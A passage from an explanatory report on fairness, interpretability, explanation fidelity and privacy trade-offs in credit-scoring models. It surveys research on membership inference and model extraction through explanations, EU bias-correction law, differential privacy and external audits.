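The hard case is a rule whose mixed-quality cells each contain only one group. Kleinberg and Mullainathan use the disadvantage condition to prove that, under such a rule, some A-applicant must outrank a D-applicant with identical features. The new rule can then raise the D-applicant, lower the A-applicant, or put both in a new cell at their true value. To preserve the order of the other cells, it may move only a small, randomly chosen fraction of the people with those features, so it may treat identical applicants differently.

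The theorem guarantees that a better rule exists, but not that every more complex model is fairer. Ranking everyone by their essays is more complex than ignoring the essays. It raises average quality to 1.0 but cuts D's share to 11.1%. Putting D first in ties restores the share to 16.7% when there are 60 places. But with 90 places, the college would admit exactly the 90 people with strong essays, so D's share would again be 11.1%, below the 16.7% it gets from the lottery.

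### How simplification makes group membership useful

A second theorem shows that if a rule ignores group membership and averages together people of different quality, splitting its cells by group always raises efficiency and lowers equity. This follows from the disadvantage condition, because the A-applicants in such a cell have a higher average quality than the D-applicants. In the example the averages are 0.92 and 0.80, so a college that cares only about quality and doesn't read essays would fill all 60 places from group A. If it did read them, an applicant's group would give it no further information about her quality.

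Kleinberg and Mullainathan see a parallel in a field experiment by Agan and Starr on "ban the box" policies, which stop employers from asking job applicants about criminal records. Racial gaps in callbacks grew after the policies took effect. One interpretation is that employers who could no longer see an applicant's record used race to guess it.

Group membership can even predict who is qualified better than a relevant feature does. Suppose an applicant is qualified if she has at least two of three merits, and that each person in group A independently has a 90% chance of having each merit, compared with 10% in group D. The groups are the same size, and there are places for half the applicants. If a selector checks one merit and admits everyone who has it, 91.0% of those admitted will be qualified. If the selector checks only the group and admits everyone in A, 97.2% will be. This example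 is adapted from the paper and works only when the gap between the groups is extreme.

### Whether anyone could use the better rule

The improved rule in the example has to use membership in D. Suppose the college ignores group and admits a fraction s of the strong essays and w of the weak ones. Filling 60 places requires 90s + 30w = 60, so D receives 10s + 10w = 20 − 20s places. Admitting more of the strong essays raises quality but reduces D's places, so no rule that ignores group can increase both.

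Kleinberg and Mullainathan defend their use of group membership by noting that the disadvantage might be geographic or educational, which admissions officers already take into account. Where the law prohibits using a characteristic, they argue, lawmakers need this kind of analysis to understand the prohibition's downsides. The analysis can reasonably inform a legislature, but it doesn't help a bank that has to choose a model today. A US lender that moved applicants up its list because of their ethnicity would probably be discriminating intentionally, which credit law forbids with or without an effects test. In 2023 the US Supreme Court also ruled against race-conscious college admissions. For ethnicity, then, the theorem often compares the simple rule with an alternative that the decision-maker is not allowed to use.

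The result also depends on defining equity as D's share of places. Equal opportunity, Hardt and colleagues' criterion, requires people with strong essays to have the same chance of admission in both groups. The simple lottery meets it, since everyone has a 50% chance. The "improved" rule does not, because it admits everyone with a strong essay from D but only 45.5% of those from A.

In *Trade-Offs between Fairness and Interpretability in Machine Learning*, Agarwal proved a similar theorem with a different measure, which counts wrong decisions and gives more weight to those that hurt group D. For rules that ignore group membership, this version does not need the disadvantage condition, which is demanding. Kleinberg and Mullainathan constructed a case in which one simple rule cannot be improved even though group A has the higher average quality, 0.18 against 0.17. But Agarwal's better rule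 also works by picking out members of D, so it faces the same legal obstacle.

### The case for interpretable models

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist, argued for interpretable models in a well-known 2019 article, *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*. She wrote that an explanation of a complex model must sometimes be wrong, because an explanation that always matched the model could replace it. She also disputed the common belief that interpretable models are less accurate. On structured data with meaningful features, such as a loan file, simple models often predict about as well as complex ones.

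If Rudin is right about a given data set, the theorems matter less there. They compare a simple rule with one built from the true f, which nobody knows. A real complex model only estimates f from limited data, and it may fit random quirks in those data as if they were real differences between people. Kleinberg and Mullainathan acknowledge that learning methods simplify partly for this reason, for example by not splitting a decision tree's cells when they become too small. To single out D's best applicants, a college would need records of enough similar people to know that such people do well.

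However, a simple model can match a complex one in overall accuracy and still be less fair to a small group, because that group contributes little to the total. In the bank's data, wrongly refusing 12 more of group B's repayers would lower overall accuracy by only 1.2 percentage points but B's true positive rate by 10. Anyone comparing a simple model with a complex one should therefore compare them within each group.

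The theorems also depend on a particular definition of simplicity, in which a simple model sorts people into cells. A points scorecard doesn't do this, and its totals can differ for almost every applicant. Both papers leave linear models like this as an open question. Scorecards still carry risk, since one that omits the essay gives the same score to applicants who differ only in the strength of their essays.

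### Simple and complex models on real data

In *Unpacking the Black Box*, Blattner, Nelson and Spiess (2021) made the comparison closest to the bank's situation. They trained a complex credit-scoring model on more than 200,000 US borrowers, using over 500 features, and compared it with a linear regression on a few key variables. An unconstrained lender using the complex model would be 4.5 percentage points more likely to approve non-minority applicants than minority applicants. The simple model narrowed the gap by only 1.0 point and predicted default considerably less well.

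They then simulated a regulator who sees only a short summary of how the complex model's scores depend on a few variables, and uses it to restrict the lender. The gap fell to 0.9 points when the summary used the variables that best described the model's average behaviour. It fell almost to zero when the summary used the variables most closely related to differences between the groups, and the model still predicted default well. The simple model was somewhat fairer than the unregulated complex one, but much less fair than the regulated one. Blattner and colleagues conclude that a regulator should insist on simple models only when the lender's aims differ greatly from the regulator's, or when simplicity reduces accuracy only slightly.

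In *Learning Optimal Fair Decision Trees*, Jo, Aghaei and Benson (2022) instead held fairness fixed by searching for the most accurate decision tree that kept the disparity between groups below a set limit. At the same limit, their trees were about 4.2 percentage points less accurate than the best complex models. Decision trees meet Kleinberg and Mullainathan's definition of simplicity, so this suggests that simplicity reduces accuracy at a given level of fairness for at least some of the models their theorem covers.

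Other results are less clear. *SoK*, a survey (Ferry, Aïvodji and colleagues, 2023), describes an experiment that varied the number of features a model could use. Whether fewer features made the model fairer depended mostly on how the sensitive attribute, the other features and the outcome were correlated. The survey also describes the reverse conflict, in which methods for making a model fairer make it harder to understand. Some transform the input data so much that features such as income or age no longer have a recognisable meaning.

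*Fair Interpretable Representation Learning with Correction Vectors* (2022) tested a way around that problem by requiring the model to show its adjustment to each original feature. The researchers trained each method 100 times with this requirement and 100 times without it. They found no statistically significant difference in fairness, except for one ranking method on a law-school data set. This may be because the requirement, unlike dropping a feature, doesn't force the model to treat different people alike.

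A bank might also compromise by using simple rules for clear cases and a complex model for the rest. Jabbar Zare, Aïvodji and colleagues (2026) found in *When Interpretability Is Unequally Distributed* that such hybrids can distribute interpretability unfairly. If the bank's rules decided 600 of the 800 applications in group A and 60 of the 200 in group B, 75% of A but only 30% of B would get a decision that a person could follow. The researchers call this 45-point difference the interpretability coverage disparity.

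Researchers trained about 10,000 models with each of four methods that combine interpretable rules with a complex model. On three data sets, they measured how much the share of interpretable decisions differed by age, gender and race. The gap was usually largest when the rules and the complex model each handled a substantial share of cases, and in several settings it came close to 100 percentage points. In the COMPAS data on criminal defendants in Florida, one method generally gave African-American defendants fewer interpretable decisions than other groups.

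Jabbar Zare and colleagues then changed two of the methods to discard any set of rules with a disparity above 5 points in the training data. This greatly reduced the disparity on new cases and barely changed accuracy. It also often narrowed gaps in approval and true positive rates. Many hybrids are about equally accurate, so a developer can choose one that treats groups more evenly while losing little accuracy.

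### Explanations that fit one group better

Keeping the complex model and explaining it afterwards avoids simplifying the decision, but the explanation still simplifies the model. Suppose the bank trains a small decision tree as a surrogate. The tree gives the same answer as the model for 760 of the 800 applicants in group A (95%) and 160 of the 200 in group B (80%). Its overall fidelity is 92%, so anyone who sees only that figure will overestimate how well the tree explains decisions about group B.

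Balagopalan, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *The Road to Explainability is Paved with Bias*, proposed two measures of such fidelity gaps. The maximum gap from average is the overall fidelity minus that of the group with the lowest fidelity, or 12 points in this example. The mean gap between groups is the average difference in fidelity across all pairs of groups. The bank has only one pair, so this gap is 15 points.

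They applied both measures to four data sets, using neural networks and logistic regressions as the models to explain. The table shows the neural network results, in percentage points, for explanations from LIME and a surrogate decision tree.

| What the model predicts | Groups compared | LIME: maximum gap from average | LIME: mean gap | Tree: maximum gap from average | Tree: mean gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
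| Income above $50,000 | 2, by sex | 6.9 | 20.6 | 1.1 | 3.4 |
| Passing the bar exam | 5, by race | 21.4 | 12.2 | 11.5 | 7.4 |
| Death in intensive care | 2, by sex | 0.8 | 1.4 | 1.1 | 2.0 |
| Reoffending | 2, by race | 0.9 | 2.4 | 0.9 | 2.3 |

The gaps were large on two data sets and small on the other two. LIME's gaps were mostly smaller for logistic regression, a linear model that LIME's weighted sums can imitate more closely. The group with the worse explanations was not always the smaller one. On the income data, gaps of 6.9 and 20.6 points can both be correct only if that group made up about two-thirds of the people, which in that data set means men.

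SHAP had no gaps between groups when it used every feature, because its values always add up to the model's output. When the researchers limited both methods to fewer features, gaps appeared in SHAP's explanations and grew in LIME's. A bank that has to keep its explanations short enough for applicants to understand may therefore give one group much less accurate explanations than another.

Fidelity gaps can also make a model look fairer than it is. Let B(x) be the model's decision, 1 for approval and 0 for refusal, and let E(x) = B(x) + e(x) be the surrogate's decision, where e(x) is its error. Averaging within each group and subtracting, the surrogate's gap in approval rates equals the model's gap plus the difference in average error between the groups. Suppose the tree's 40 mistakes in group A are 20 in each direction, so it still approves 80%. In group B, it approves 30 people whom the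 model refuses and refuses 10 whom the model approves, so it approves 70% instead of 60%. The tree then shows a gap of 10 percentage points, while the model's gap is 20.

### What a worse explanation costs

A wrong explanation may lead an applicant to spend a year fixing something that had little to do with her refusal, and it gives a loan officer a poorer basis for deciding whether to override the model. To estimate the effect on decisions, Balagopalan and colleagues simulated an admissions officer who uses a model and its explanations to admit law students. As they widened the fidelity gap between men and women, the gap in the accuracy of the officer's decisions widened too. They estimated that, with 60,000 applicants a year, unfair explanations would cause more than 200 wrong decisions.

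That number is weak evidence because no real officers took part. The researchers took the officer's chances of deciding correctly from earlier experiments on a different task and assumed they would carry over to admissions. Baer and colleagues' heatmap experiment supports the assumption that less accurate explanations help people less, but it did not compare groups.

Balagopalan and colleagues also tried to close the gaps. One method trained LIME's local models twice, the second time giving extra weight to the cases those models had got wrong. This reduced the gaps on three of the four data sets when the model being explained was a neural network, though gaps of 1 to 2 points remained in some cases. Training a surrogate tree on equal numbers of examples from each group did not reliably reduce the gaps, and in one case made the gap substantially larger.

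Making the underlying model fairer only partly helped. On the bar-exam data, it cut the tree's mean gap from 7.4 points to 0.8, but the gap in how well the tree reproduced the model's ranking of people rose from 5.8 points to 7.0. A bank that has fixed its approval rates therefore has to check its explanations separately.

### Later work on fair explanations

According to *Trustworthy AI Must Account for Interactions* (2025), Dai and colleagues also found that explanations of neural networks often have unequal fidelity across groups. Ferry and colleagues report that Dai's team also considered whether explanations were stable, consistent and short, and that the disparities depended on both the type of model and the explanation method. In *Gender Bias in Explainability* (2025), Dhaini and Erdogan found significant gender differences in the faithfulness, robustness and complexity of feature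 attributions for five language models.

Fidelity gaps are hard to measure for small groups. *Mitigating Demographic Disparities in Explanation-Human Alignment via Rationale Regularization* (2026) explains why this holds for measures of explanation quality in general. The variance of a group's average score is σ²/n, where σ² is the variance of individual scores and n is the number of people, so smaller groups have noisier averages. If the bank tested its surrogate on a tenth of its applicants, it would have only 20 people from group B. A measured fidelity of 80% would have a standard error of about 9 points, and the bank could not confidently distinguish the 15-point gap from chance. Looking for the worst of several groups adds to the problem, because a small group can come last by chance. The paper recommends reporting confidence intervals and interpreting results for small groups cautiously.

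Explanations that are equally faithful across groups can still be unfair in other ways. Popoola and Sheppard (2026), in *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, propose that people who are alike in every relevant respect should receive the same kinds of explanation whatever their group. In their example, two loan applicants differ only in group and both are approved, but the model penalises one more heavily for debt. Faithful explanations would show different reasons for the two applicants, and the fault would lie in the model. Making the explanations match without changing the model would hide the unequal treatment.

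Faithful explanations can also be harder for one group to act on than for another. Ferry and colleagues describe research on the "cost of recourse", the effort a person needs to make the change that a counterfactual explanation describes. If refused loan applicants in group A typically had to clear one missed payment and those in group B had to clear three, every refusal letter could be accurate, but people in group B would still find it harder to get a loan.

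## What explanations and bias checks cost in privacy and trade secrecy

When a bank accurately explains to an applicant why it refused them, it reveals something about its model, and sometimes about the people whose records it used for training. To check the model for bias, the bank needs facts about its applicants, such as their ethnicity, that privacy law discourages it from holding.

### How an explanation reveals more than a prediction

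Suppose the bank uses a scorecard with 12 inputs, so that an applicant's score is

f(x) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₁₂x₁₂,

where each w is the weight on one input. Many explanation methods start from the input gradient, which measures how much the output changes when each input rises slightly. In this model, a one-unit rise in input i changes the score by wᵢ for every applicant, so the gradient for a single application is the full list of weights. A competitor who saw only scores would need 12 well-chosen applications to work out the same list.

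In *Model Reconstruction from Model Explanations*, Milli, Schmidt and colleagues (2018) tested how far this applies to complex models. They trained networks to classify images, then trained copies on the originals' predictions, with or without gradients. On handwritten digits, the copy of one network reached 95% accuracy after 10 queries that returned gradients, compared with 1,000 that returned only labels. For two larger networks that classified photographs, gradients reduced the number of queries needed only about tenfold. SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over slightly altered inputs to make the explanation clearer, offered practically no protection against copying.

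They also proved that, under certain assumptions, an outsider can recover a network with one hidden layer of h units using roughly h log h gradient queries, regardless of how many inputs the network has. With predictions alone, the number of queries also grows with the number of inputs.

A determined outsider can often copy a model from its predictions, so an explanation is responsible only for the difference it makes. Oksuz, Halimi and Ayday (2026), in *SoK: Privacy Attacks on Machine Learning via Explainable AI*, define this added leakage as

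Δ = M(prediction and explanation) − M(prediction only),

where M is the attacker's success. The attacker's method, background knowledge and number of queries must be the same in both terms.

A September 2026 review covers 25 studies of three kinds of attack: copying the model, working out whether a particular person's record was in the training data (membership inference), and reconstructing private facts about a person from an explanation. The review found no type of explanation that was unsafe in every setting, and no defence that worked in all of them.

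Many of the studies do not isolate Δ, because they introduced a better attack and added explanations at the same time. Liu and colleagues, for example, reported strong membership inference with explanations, but a version of their attack without explanations also did much better than older ones. In a clearer comparison using recordings of brain activity, Ezzeddine and colleagues found that adding counterfactual explanations raised the accuracy of their membership inference from 58% to 77%.

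### When explanations expose the training data

Shokri, Strobel and Zick (2019), in *On the Privacy Risks of Model Explanations*, ran membership inference attacks on six data sets. Half of the records they tested came from the training data, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. Training tends to push a model's decision boundary away from the training records, so a small change to one of them barely changes the output, and the gradient is small. They therefore took larger gradients as a sign that a record was not in the training data.

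| Data | Accuracy on training records | Accuracy on new records | Did gradients reveal membership? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shopping histories | 100% | 75% | Yes |
| Texas hospital stays | 98% | 52% | Yes |
| Photographs, 100 classes | 97% | 29% | No |
| Photographs, 10 classes | 93% | 53% | No |
| Diabetic patients | 64% | 61% | No |
| US census incomes | 85% | 85% | No |

The attack worked on two data sets where the model had overfitted, meaning it did much better on records it had already seen. It failed on the diabetic patients and the census incomes, where the model had hardly overfitted and each record had fewer than 130 features. It also failed on the photographs, despite overfitting, because gradients varied too much from one picture to the next for this method to use them. The attack worked on only one of the two sets of hospital medical data, so the subject of the data is a poor guide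 to the risk.

Explanations from LIME and SmoothGrad gave the attacker no advantage over guessing, but Shokri and colleagues suspected that they were private because they described the model poorly. Both methods query the model about altered records unlike any real ones. SmoothGrad also illustrates why nobody can rank explanation methods by safety, since it protected the training data in this experiment but exposed the model in Milli's.

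Combining explanations with predictions and the model's loss (a measure of its error on each record) gave the attacker no better results than using the strongest of the three alone. Explanations can therefore add no leakage when a service already publishes detailed scores. The risk is greater for a bank that tells applicants only "approved" or "refused", because an explanation may be the first detailed information it releases.

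The review's most relevant result for lending comes from Pawelczyk and colleagues, who used the distance between a person's record and its counterfactual to infer whether the record was in the training data. On HELOC, a set of home-equity credit data, one method of generating counterfactuals let them identify 5.13% of the training records while wrongly flagging 1% of other people. That is about five times better than chance, but it left most of the borrowers unidentified. Results from several of their tests on census and diabetes data were close to chance.

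Example-based explanations expose people more directly because they show the training records that most influenced a decision. A bank that used them would in effect be showing an applicant the files of similar past borrowers. Shokri and colleagues found that unusual records tend to have more influence on a model, which puts the data of minorities at high risk of exposure. The bank could withhold those records, but people from those minorities might then get worse explanations.

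### When an explanation exposes the person it is about

A person's own explanation can reveal private facts about her even if the bank never used her record for training. In a linear model that treats inputs as independent, the exact SHAP value for income is

SHAP = w × (income − average income).

Suppose w is 0.01 points per euro of monthly income and the average is €3,000. If a leaked letter gives income a value of −8 points, anyone who knows those two numbers can work out that the applicant earns €2,200. The review describes work by Toma and Kikuchi showing that exact SHAP values reveal the whole record in this way when the model is a linear regression. Complex models and approximate SHAP values make reconstruction less certain. Duddu and Boutet inferred race or sex from explanations even after removing those attributes from the model's data, because other inputs were correlated with them.

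The bank therefore has to protect its explanation letters as carefully as it protects the applications. The review's comparison shows that no defence covers everything that explanations can expose.

| Defence | What it helps to protect | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Differentially private training | Whether someone's record was in the training data | The file behind a new applicant's explanation, and the model's secrecy |
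| Clipping, masking or adding noise to explanations | Membership in the training data | Copying and reconstruction, unless tested separately |
| Differentially private counterfactuals | The model's secrecy | Other types of explanation |
| Limits on queries | The model's secrecy | Attacks that need few queries or spread them over many accounts |
| Access controls and deletion of stored explanations | The applicant's file | Letters that applicants share themselves |

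Protecting one output can also leave another exposed. Liu and colleagues tested a defence that disguised a model's prediction scores but left its explanations unchanged. Their attack still ranked a random training record above a random outside record at least 87% of the time. Yan and colleagues found that slightly altering the explanations changed the accuracy of an attacker's copy of the model by less than 0.7 percentage points.

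Most of these attacks require an attacker to submit many records and receive an explanation for each. A public website that explained the decision on any application typed into it would allow this. Sending each genuine applicant an explanation by letter instead would make the attacks slow and expensive, though the letters would still need protection from theft.

### How well one defence worked on images

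*DeepLeak* (Ben Hmida, Sbeih and colleagues, January 2026) reported a broader test of defences against membership inference. The study applied 15 explanation methods to three sets of images, then reduced the leakage by changing each method's settings or by clipping extreme values, removing weak ones and adding noise. The table gives the share of training images an attacker could identify while wrongly flagging 0.1% of other images, before and after these changes. Anchors is an explanation method that identifies which features of an input are enough to fix the model's answer.

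| Method | Photographs, 10 classes | Photographs, 100 classes | Traffic signs |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP | 5.0% → 0.0% | 11.8% → 0.1% | 28.8% → 0.3% |
| LIME | 10.3% → 0.1% | 10.3% → 1.1% | 21.5% → 0.1% |
| Anchors | 45.4% → 14.2% | 43.3% → 20.0% | 80.8% → 0.0% |

The paper summarises the reduction as 46.5% to 95%, with an average loss of usefulness below about 3.3%, but its detailed results range from 54% to 100%. Even the largest reductions can leave a problem, since an attacker could still use Anchors explanations to identify one in five training photographs in the 100-class set.

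The 3.3% average for lost usefulness needs more caution because Ben Hmida and colleagues measured stability, meaning how little an explanation changes when the input changes slightly. A method that produced the same blank picture for every input would be perfectly stable but uninformative. Adding noise alone to one method's explanations of traffic signs improved their stability score by 88%, although noise does not obviously make a picture easier to understand. The average also covers only the eight cases out of 45 in which stability became worse, and the largest loss was 8.4%. No people judged the explanations, and less accurate heatmaps helped people less in Baer and colleagues' experiment, so a bank would have to test protected explanations on its own staff and applicants.

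The leakage measured before the changes may also overstate what a real attacker would achieve. In the main experiment, the attacker already had some of the training images, and the researchers chose the best of 20 attempts. When they gave the attacker separate images from the 10-class set, identification through LIME fell from 10.3% to 4.6%, but identification rose for three of the seven methods tested, including SHAP.

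None of this shows how much a loan or medical model would leak, or how well the same changes would protect it. A photograph has thousands of closely related pixels, while a loan file has a few dozen inputs that mean different things. Shokri's results on tabular records ranged from clear leakage to none. Removing a weak pixel from a heatmap may do little harm, but removing a weak input from a loan explanation could hide the missed payment an applicant wants to dispute. The changes also have no mathematical guarantee, so a better attack might defeat them, and someone who obtained many noisy explanations of the same case might average out the noise.

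### Bias checks need data that privacy rules protect

The bank must know which group each applicant belongs to in order to calculate that it approves 90% of the people in group A who would repay and 80% of those in group B. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives extra protection to "special categories" of data, including ethnic origin, religion, health and sexual orientation. Sex and age are not among them, so a European lender can compare men with women more easily than it can compare ethnic groups.

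The simplest way to get the data is to ask people to volunteer it for the bias check only. This respects their choice and lets them describe themselves, but those who answer may differ from those who don't. Suppose half of the approved repayers in each group answer. Half of A's refused repayers also answer, but only a quarter of B's do, perhaps because they distrust the bank. The bank would then see 48 approvals among 54 repayers in group B (88.9%) and 288 among 320 in group A (90%). The 10-point gap would appear to be 1.1 points.

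The bank could instead infer each person's group, for example from surname and address. This would give everyone a label, but some labels would be wrong. If the method put 10% of A's repayers in group B and 30% of B's in group A, and these errors were unrelated to the bank's decisions, the measured rates would be 89.4% for A and 84.3% for B. Each labelled group would contain members of the other, which would hide about half of the gap. Errors related to the decisions could also make the gap look larger. If the method recognised B's members mainly by their poor neighbourhoods, it would miss the richer ones, whom the bank approves more often.

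Inference also assigns people an ethnicity they never disclosed and may not recognise as their own. The EU Court of Justice held in 2022 that data which indirectly reveal a protected characteristic can count as special-category data, so inference is still subject to EU privacy law.

A third arrangement keeps the bank from seeing the labels. A trusted body, such as a statistics office, holds people's ethnicity, the bank supplies its decisions under coded identifiers, and the body returns only the rates for each group. This protects applicants from curious or prejudiced staff at the bank. But someone must be able to match the two sets of records, the trusted body becomes a target for theft, and its records may be old or incomplete. Developers would also find faults harder to diagnose, because they would see that B's rate was low but not know which 24 refused repayers to examine. Small groups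 are also a problem, because a rate calculated from one person reveals the bank's decision about that person.

The best choice depends on the purpose. Voluntary answers suit a lender that can persuade most applicants to respond. Inferred labels can be used to screen a large portfolio for big gaps if the lender has measured how often the labels are wrong. Using a third party keeps sensitive data most separate from lending decisions, if the law allows the transfer.

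### The EU's exception for correcting bias

The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, widened the EU AI Act's exception for bias checks. The original exception, in Article 10(5), covered only providers of high-risk systems, meaning the organisations that develop them or have them developed under their own name. The Omnibus replaced it with Article 4a, which also covers deployers, who use a system, and providers of systems and models that are not high-risk. The amendment entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to IAPP's *Rewriting the rules of AI*. Scoring people's creditworthiness is generally a high-risk use, so Article 4a can help the bank whether it built its model or bought it.

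Article 4a allows an organisation to process special-category data only when this is strictly necessary for detecting and correcting bias. It sets six further conditions:

- Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not do the job.
- The organisation limits reuse of the data and applies up-to-date security, including pseudonymisation.
- Only authorised people have access, under confidentiality obligations, and the organisation documents it.
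- No other party receives or otherwise accesses the data.
- The organisation deletes the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first.
- Its records explain why the processing was strictly necessary and why other data would not have worked.

The fourth condition makes it difficult to use a trusted third party. As worded, it would bar a bank from sending ethnicity data collected under Article 4a to a university or an outside auditor for analysis. The article does not specify whether a contractor working under the bank's instructions counts as another party. If a statistics office already held the data and never gave them to the bank, the office would need its own legal basis for the comparison.

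The deletion rule protects applicants but makes the bank's claims harder to check later. If the bank corrects a bias, deletes the labels and retrains the model a year afterwards, it has to collect new data to find out whether the gap has returned. It can keep the group rates and its reasons for using the data, but nobody can recalculate those rates from the original records.

The exception also does not supply the data or require every organisation to use it. Article 4a extends the exception to deployers and to other systems, but states that this extension creates no obligation to look for bias. A bank that only buys a scoring system may therefore check it with ethnicity data, but Article 4a does not require it to. Providers of high-risk systems have a separate duty to examine their data for bias. According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), that duty does not start for credit scoring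 until December 2027, though providers can use the exception before then to prepare.

In a joint opinion of 20 January 2026, before lawmakers adopted the change, the EU's data protection bodies supported using such data only when strictly necessary and with robust safeguards, according to National Law Review. They also wanted to limit its use to cases where the possible harm from bias was serious enough, according to Mondaq. The final text keeps the strict necessity test. For the newly covered organisations, it also requires that the possible bias be likely to affect health and safety, harm fundamental rights or lead to unlawful discrimination.

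### Why privacy noise costs small groups more

Differential privacy could let the bank publish its group rates without revealing any individual decision. A method is ε-differentially private if adding or removing one person's record changes the probability of any result by a factor of at most e^ε. A smaller ε gives stronger protection. The standard method for publishing a count adds random noise with a standard deviation of about 1.4/ε, whatever the size of the group.

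The table shows how this affects the bank's true positive rates if the bank adds noise to the number of repayers it approved in each group and the total number of repayers is public.

| ε | Typical noise in each count | Effect on A's rate (640 repayers) | Effect on B's rate (120 repayers) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.4 people | 0.2 points | 1.2 points |
| 0.1 | 14 people | 2.2 points | 11.8 points |

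At ε = 1, the bank could still see the 10-point gap between the groups. At ε = 0.1, the typical error in the measured gap would be 12 points, so the bank could mistake a fair model for a biased one, or the reverse. A lender with 100 times as many applicants could use this stronger privacy setting, because the same noise would shift group B's rate by only about 0.1 points.

The same principle limits what a model can learn during training. If removing one record can change the probability of a result by a factor of at most e^ε, removing k records can change it by a factor of at most e^(kε). Suppose ε is 0.1 and only five people in the data have a foreign credit history. Removing all five can change the probability by a factor of at most e^0.5, or about 1.65, so the trained model must behave much as it would if they had never applied. For a pattern shared by 500 people, the limit is e^50, which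 is too large to matter in practice. Differential privacy hides what is peculiar to a few people, which may include a small minority's repayment pattern.

The usual training method adds a second disadvantage. At each step, every record pulls the model's weights in the direction that would reduce its own error. The method reduces any pull stronger than a fixed limit to that limit, adds the pulls together and then adds noise. For example, a step might include 80 people from A and 20 from B, with a limit of 1. The model already predicts A well, so each A record pulls with a strength of 0.5, while each B record pulls with a strength of 4. If the records in each group all pull the same way, A's total is 40 and B's is 80. Applying the limit leaves A's total at 40 but reduces B's to 20. Noise of 10 would then be a quarter of A's pull and half of B's.

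In *Differential Privacy Has Disparate Impact on Model Accuracy* (2019), Bagdasaryan and colleagues found that training with differential privacy reduced accuracy most for under-represented groups. A model trained this way to classify faces by gender was much less accurate for black faces than for white ones, and the gap was wider than in the model trained without differential privacy. Overall accuracy can hide such a loss, as it can with simpler models.

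Weakening the guarantee reduces the loss of accuracy, but may leave little protection. If an attacker wrongly identifies 0.1% of records outside the training set as training records, differential privacy limits the share of actual training records they can identify to about e^ε × 0.1%. This is 0.27% at ε = 1, but more than 100% at ε = 8, so it sets no limit there. Ben Hmida and colleagues compared their defences with private training at ε between 8 and 10, which reduced the models' performance by 2.5% to 10%. Private training stopped most of the leakage through many explanation methods, but an attacker could still identify 42% to 67% of the training images through Anchors. A bank that chooses a value of ε therefore has to report both the protection it gives and the accuracy for each group.

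### Trade secrets and the right to an explanation

Companies also want to keep their models secret from competitors. A competitor could copy a lender's scoring model without paying to develop it, and Milli's experiments suggest that detailed explanations would make copying easier. Counterfactuals carry the same risk. In work by Aïvodji and colleagues, a copy trained on 1,000 queries matched the original model's decisions on census data about 93% of the time. The attacker in that study could choose the queries, so copying was easier than it would be for someone collecting refusal letters.

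The EU's Court of Justice considered secrecy in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, the 2025 case about the woman whom a mobile operator had refused a contract. SCL's *CJEU rules that data subjects are entitled to explanations* reports that an Austrian court had already found that the scoring company broke the GDPR, at the very least by not sufficiently explaining why it could not provide meaningful information about its scoring logic.

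The Court of Justice ruled that a company that believes an explanation would reveal a trade secret must give the disputed information to a competent court or supervisory authority (Arthur Cox, *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects*, 2025). That body then weighs the rights and interests on both sides and decides how much the person may see (MLex, *Individuals must get understandable information on credit-score workings, top EU court says*, 2025). The Court also found that EU law does not allow a blanket rule like section 4(6) of Austria's data protection act, which generally excluded access when it would endanger a business or trade secret (datenschutz notizen, *ECJ judgement on credit scoring*).

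This procedure allows a compromise between publishing the formula and refusing to explain. The authority can examine the weights, while the applicant learns which of her data the company used and how a change in them would have altered the result. The Court also thought that a complex formula would not be intelligible enough for her, so an explanation that leaves it out will often satisfy both her interest in a usable explanation and the company's interest in secrecy. These interests can still conflict when she suspects that the explanation is wrong, because she may need the formula, or an expert who can see it, to prove her case. The procedure also depends on authorities having the staff and skill to assess these claims.

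### Whether disclosure lets people game the model

Another argument for secrecy is that applicants who know how a model works will change their answers to suit it. Suppose a bank has 1,000 applicants and approves the 500 who hold a savings account, because 90% of them repay, compared with 60% of the others. The bank publishes this rule, and 300 of the others open an account with one euro in it. If they still repay at 60%, the bank now approves 800 people, of whom 630 repay. The same model's precision has fallen from 90% to 78.75%.

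If the rule instead concerned missed payments, an applicant who responded by paying her bills on time might become a better risk, which is what both she and the bank want. The danger from disclosure depends on how easily people can change an input without changing their ability or willingness to repay. People can manipulate savings accounts and self-reported job titles much more easily than verified income or years of payment history.

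Milli and colleagues mention gaming as a valid reason for a company to keep its model secret, but they do not measure how often it happens. A lender that relies on this argument should be able to say which inputs people could manipulate and how much accuracy the model would lose as a result. Secrecy may also protect the bank less than it expects, because a loan broker who submits hundreds of applications can learn the savings-account rule from the results. The broker's clients could then game the model, while applicants who cannot afford a broker would not know the rule exists.

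## When audits and disclosures make someone answerable, and when they do not

Suppose the bank posts its rates for both groups on its website. Before anyone at the bank has to answer for the gap, someone competent must examine the figures and notice that group B's repayers do worse. That person must then trace the gap to somebody who could have prevented it, perhaps the team whose software recorded foreign credit histories as zero months, or the manager who approved the model without comparing the groups. Finally, a body with power over the bank has to act. If any of these steps fails, the model will go on refusing 24 people who would repay, even though the rates are public.

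### Whether anyone needs to see inside

*Seeing without Knowing* (Ananny and Crawford, 2018) lists ten limits of transparency as a route to accountability, and several of them explain how disclosure can fail to make anyone answerable. An organisation can release so much material that nobody finds the important part. People can read a system's code without understanding how it will behave, and developers may have changed the code before a reviewer finishes reading it. People who do find a fault may have no power over the organisation responsible. The paper recommends examining the people and institutions around the software as well as the software itself.

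*Accountable Algorithms* (Kroll, Huey and colleagues, 2017) drew on computer science and law to reach a similar conclusion, that published source code does not prove that an organisation ran that code, or what data it used. If officials publish the program for a visa lottery, for example, they could still rerun the draw until they like the winners. The paper also argued that outsiders can sometimes use cryptography to verify a decision without seeing the code.

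An audit of face-analysis software supports the claim that auditors do not always need to see inside a model to hold a company answerable. In *Gender Shades* (2018), Buolamwini and Gebru tested three companies' gender classifiers on photographs of 1,270 members of parliament, without access to the models. The products misclassified up to 34.7% of darker-skinned women and at most 0.8% of lighter-skinned men. Raji and Buolamwini (2019) repeated the test in *Actionable Auditing* and found that all three companies had released new versions, which cut the error rate for darker-skinned women by 17.7 to 30.4 percentage points. Amazon and Kairos, which the first audit had not named, still had error rates of 31.4% and 22.5% for that group.

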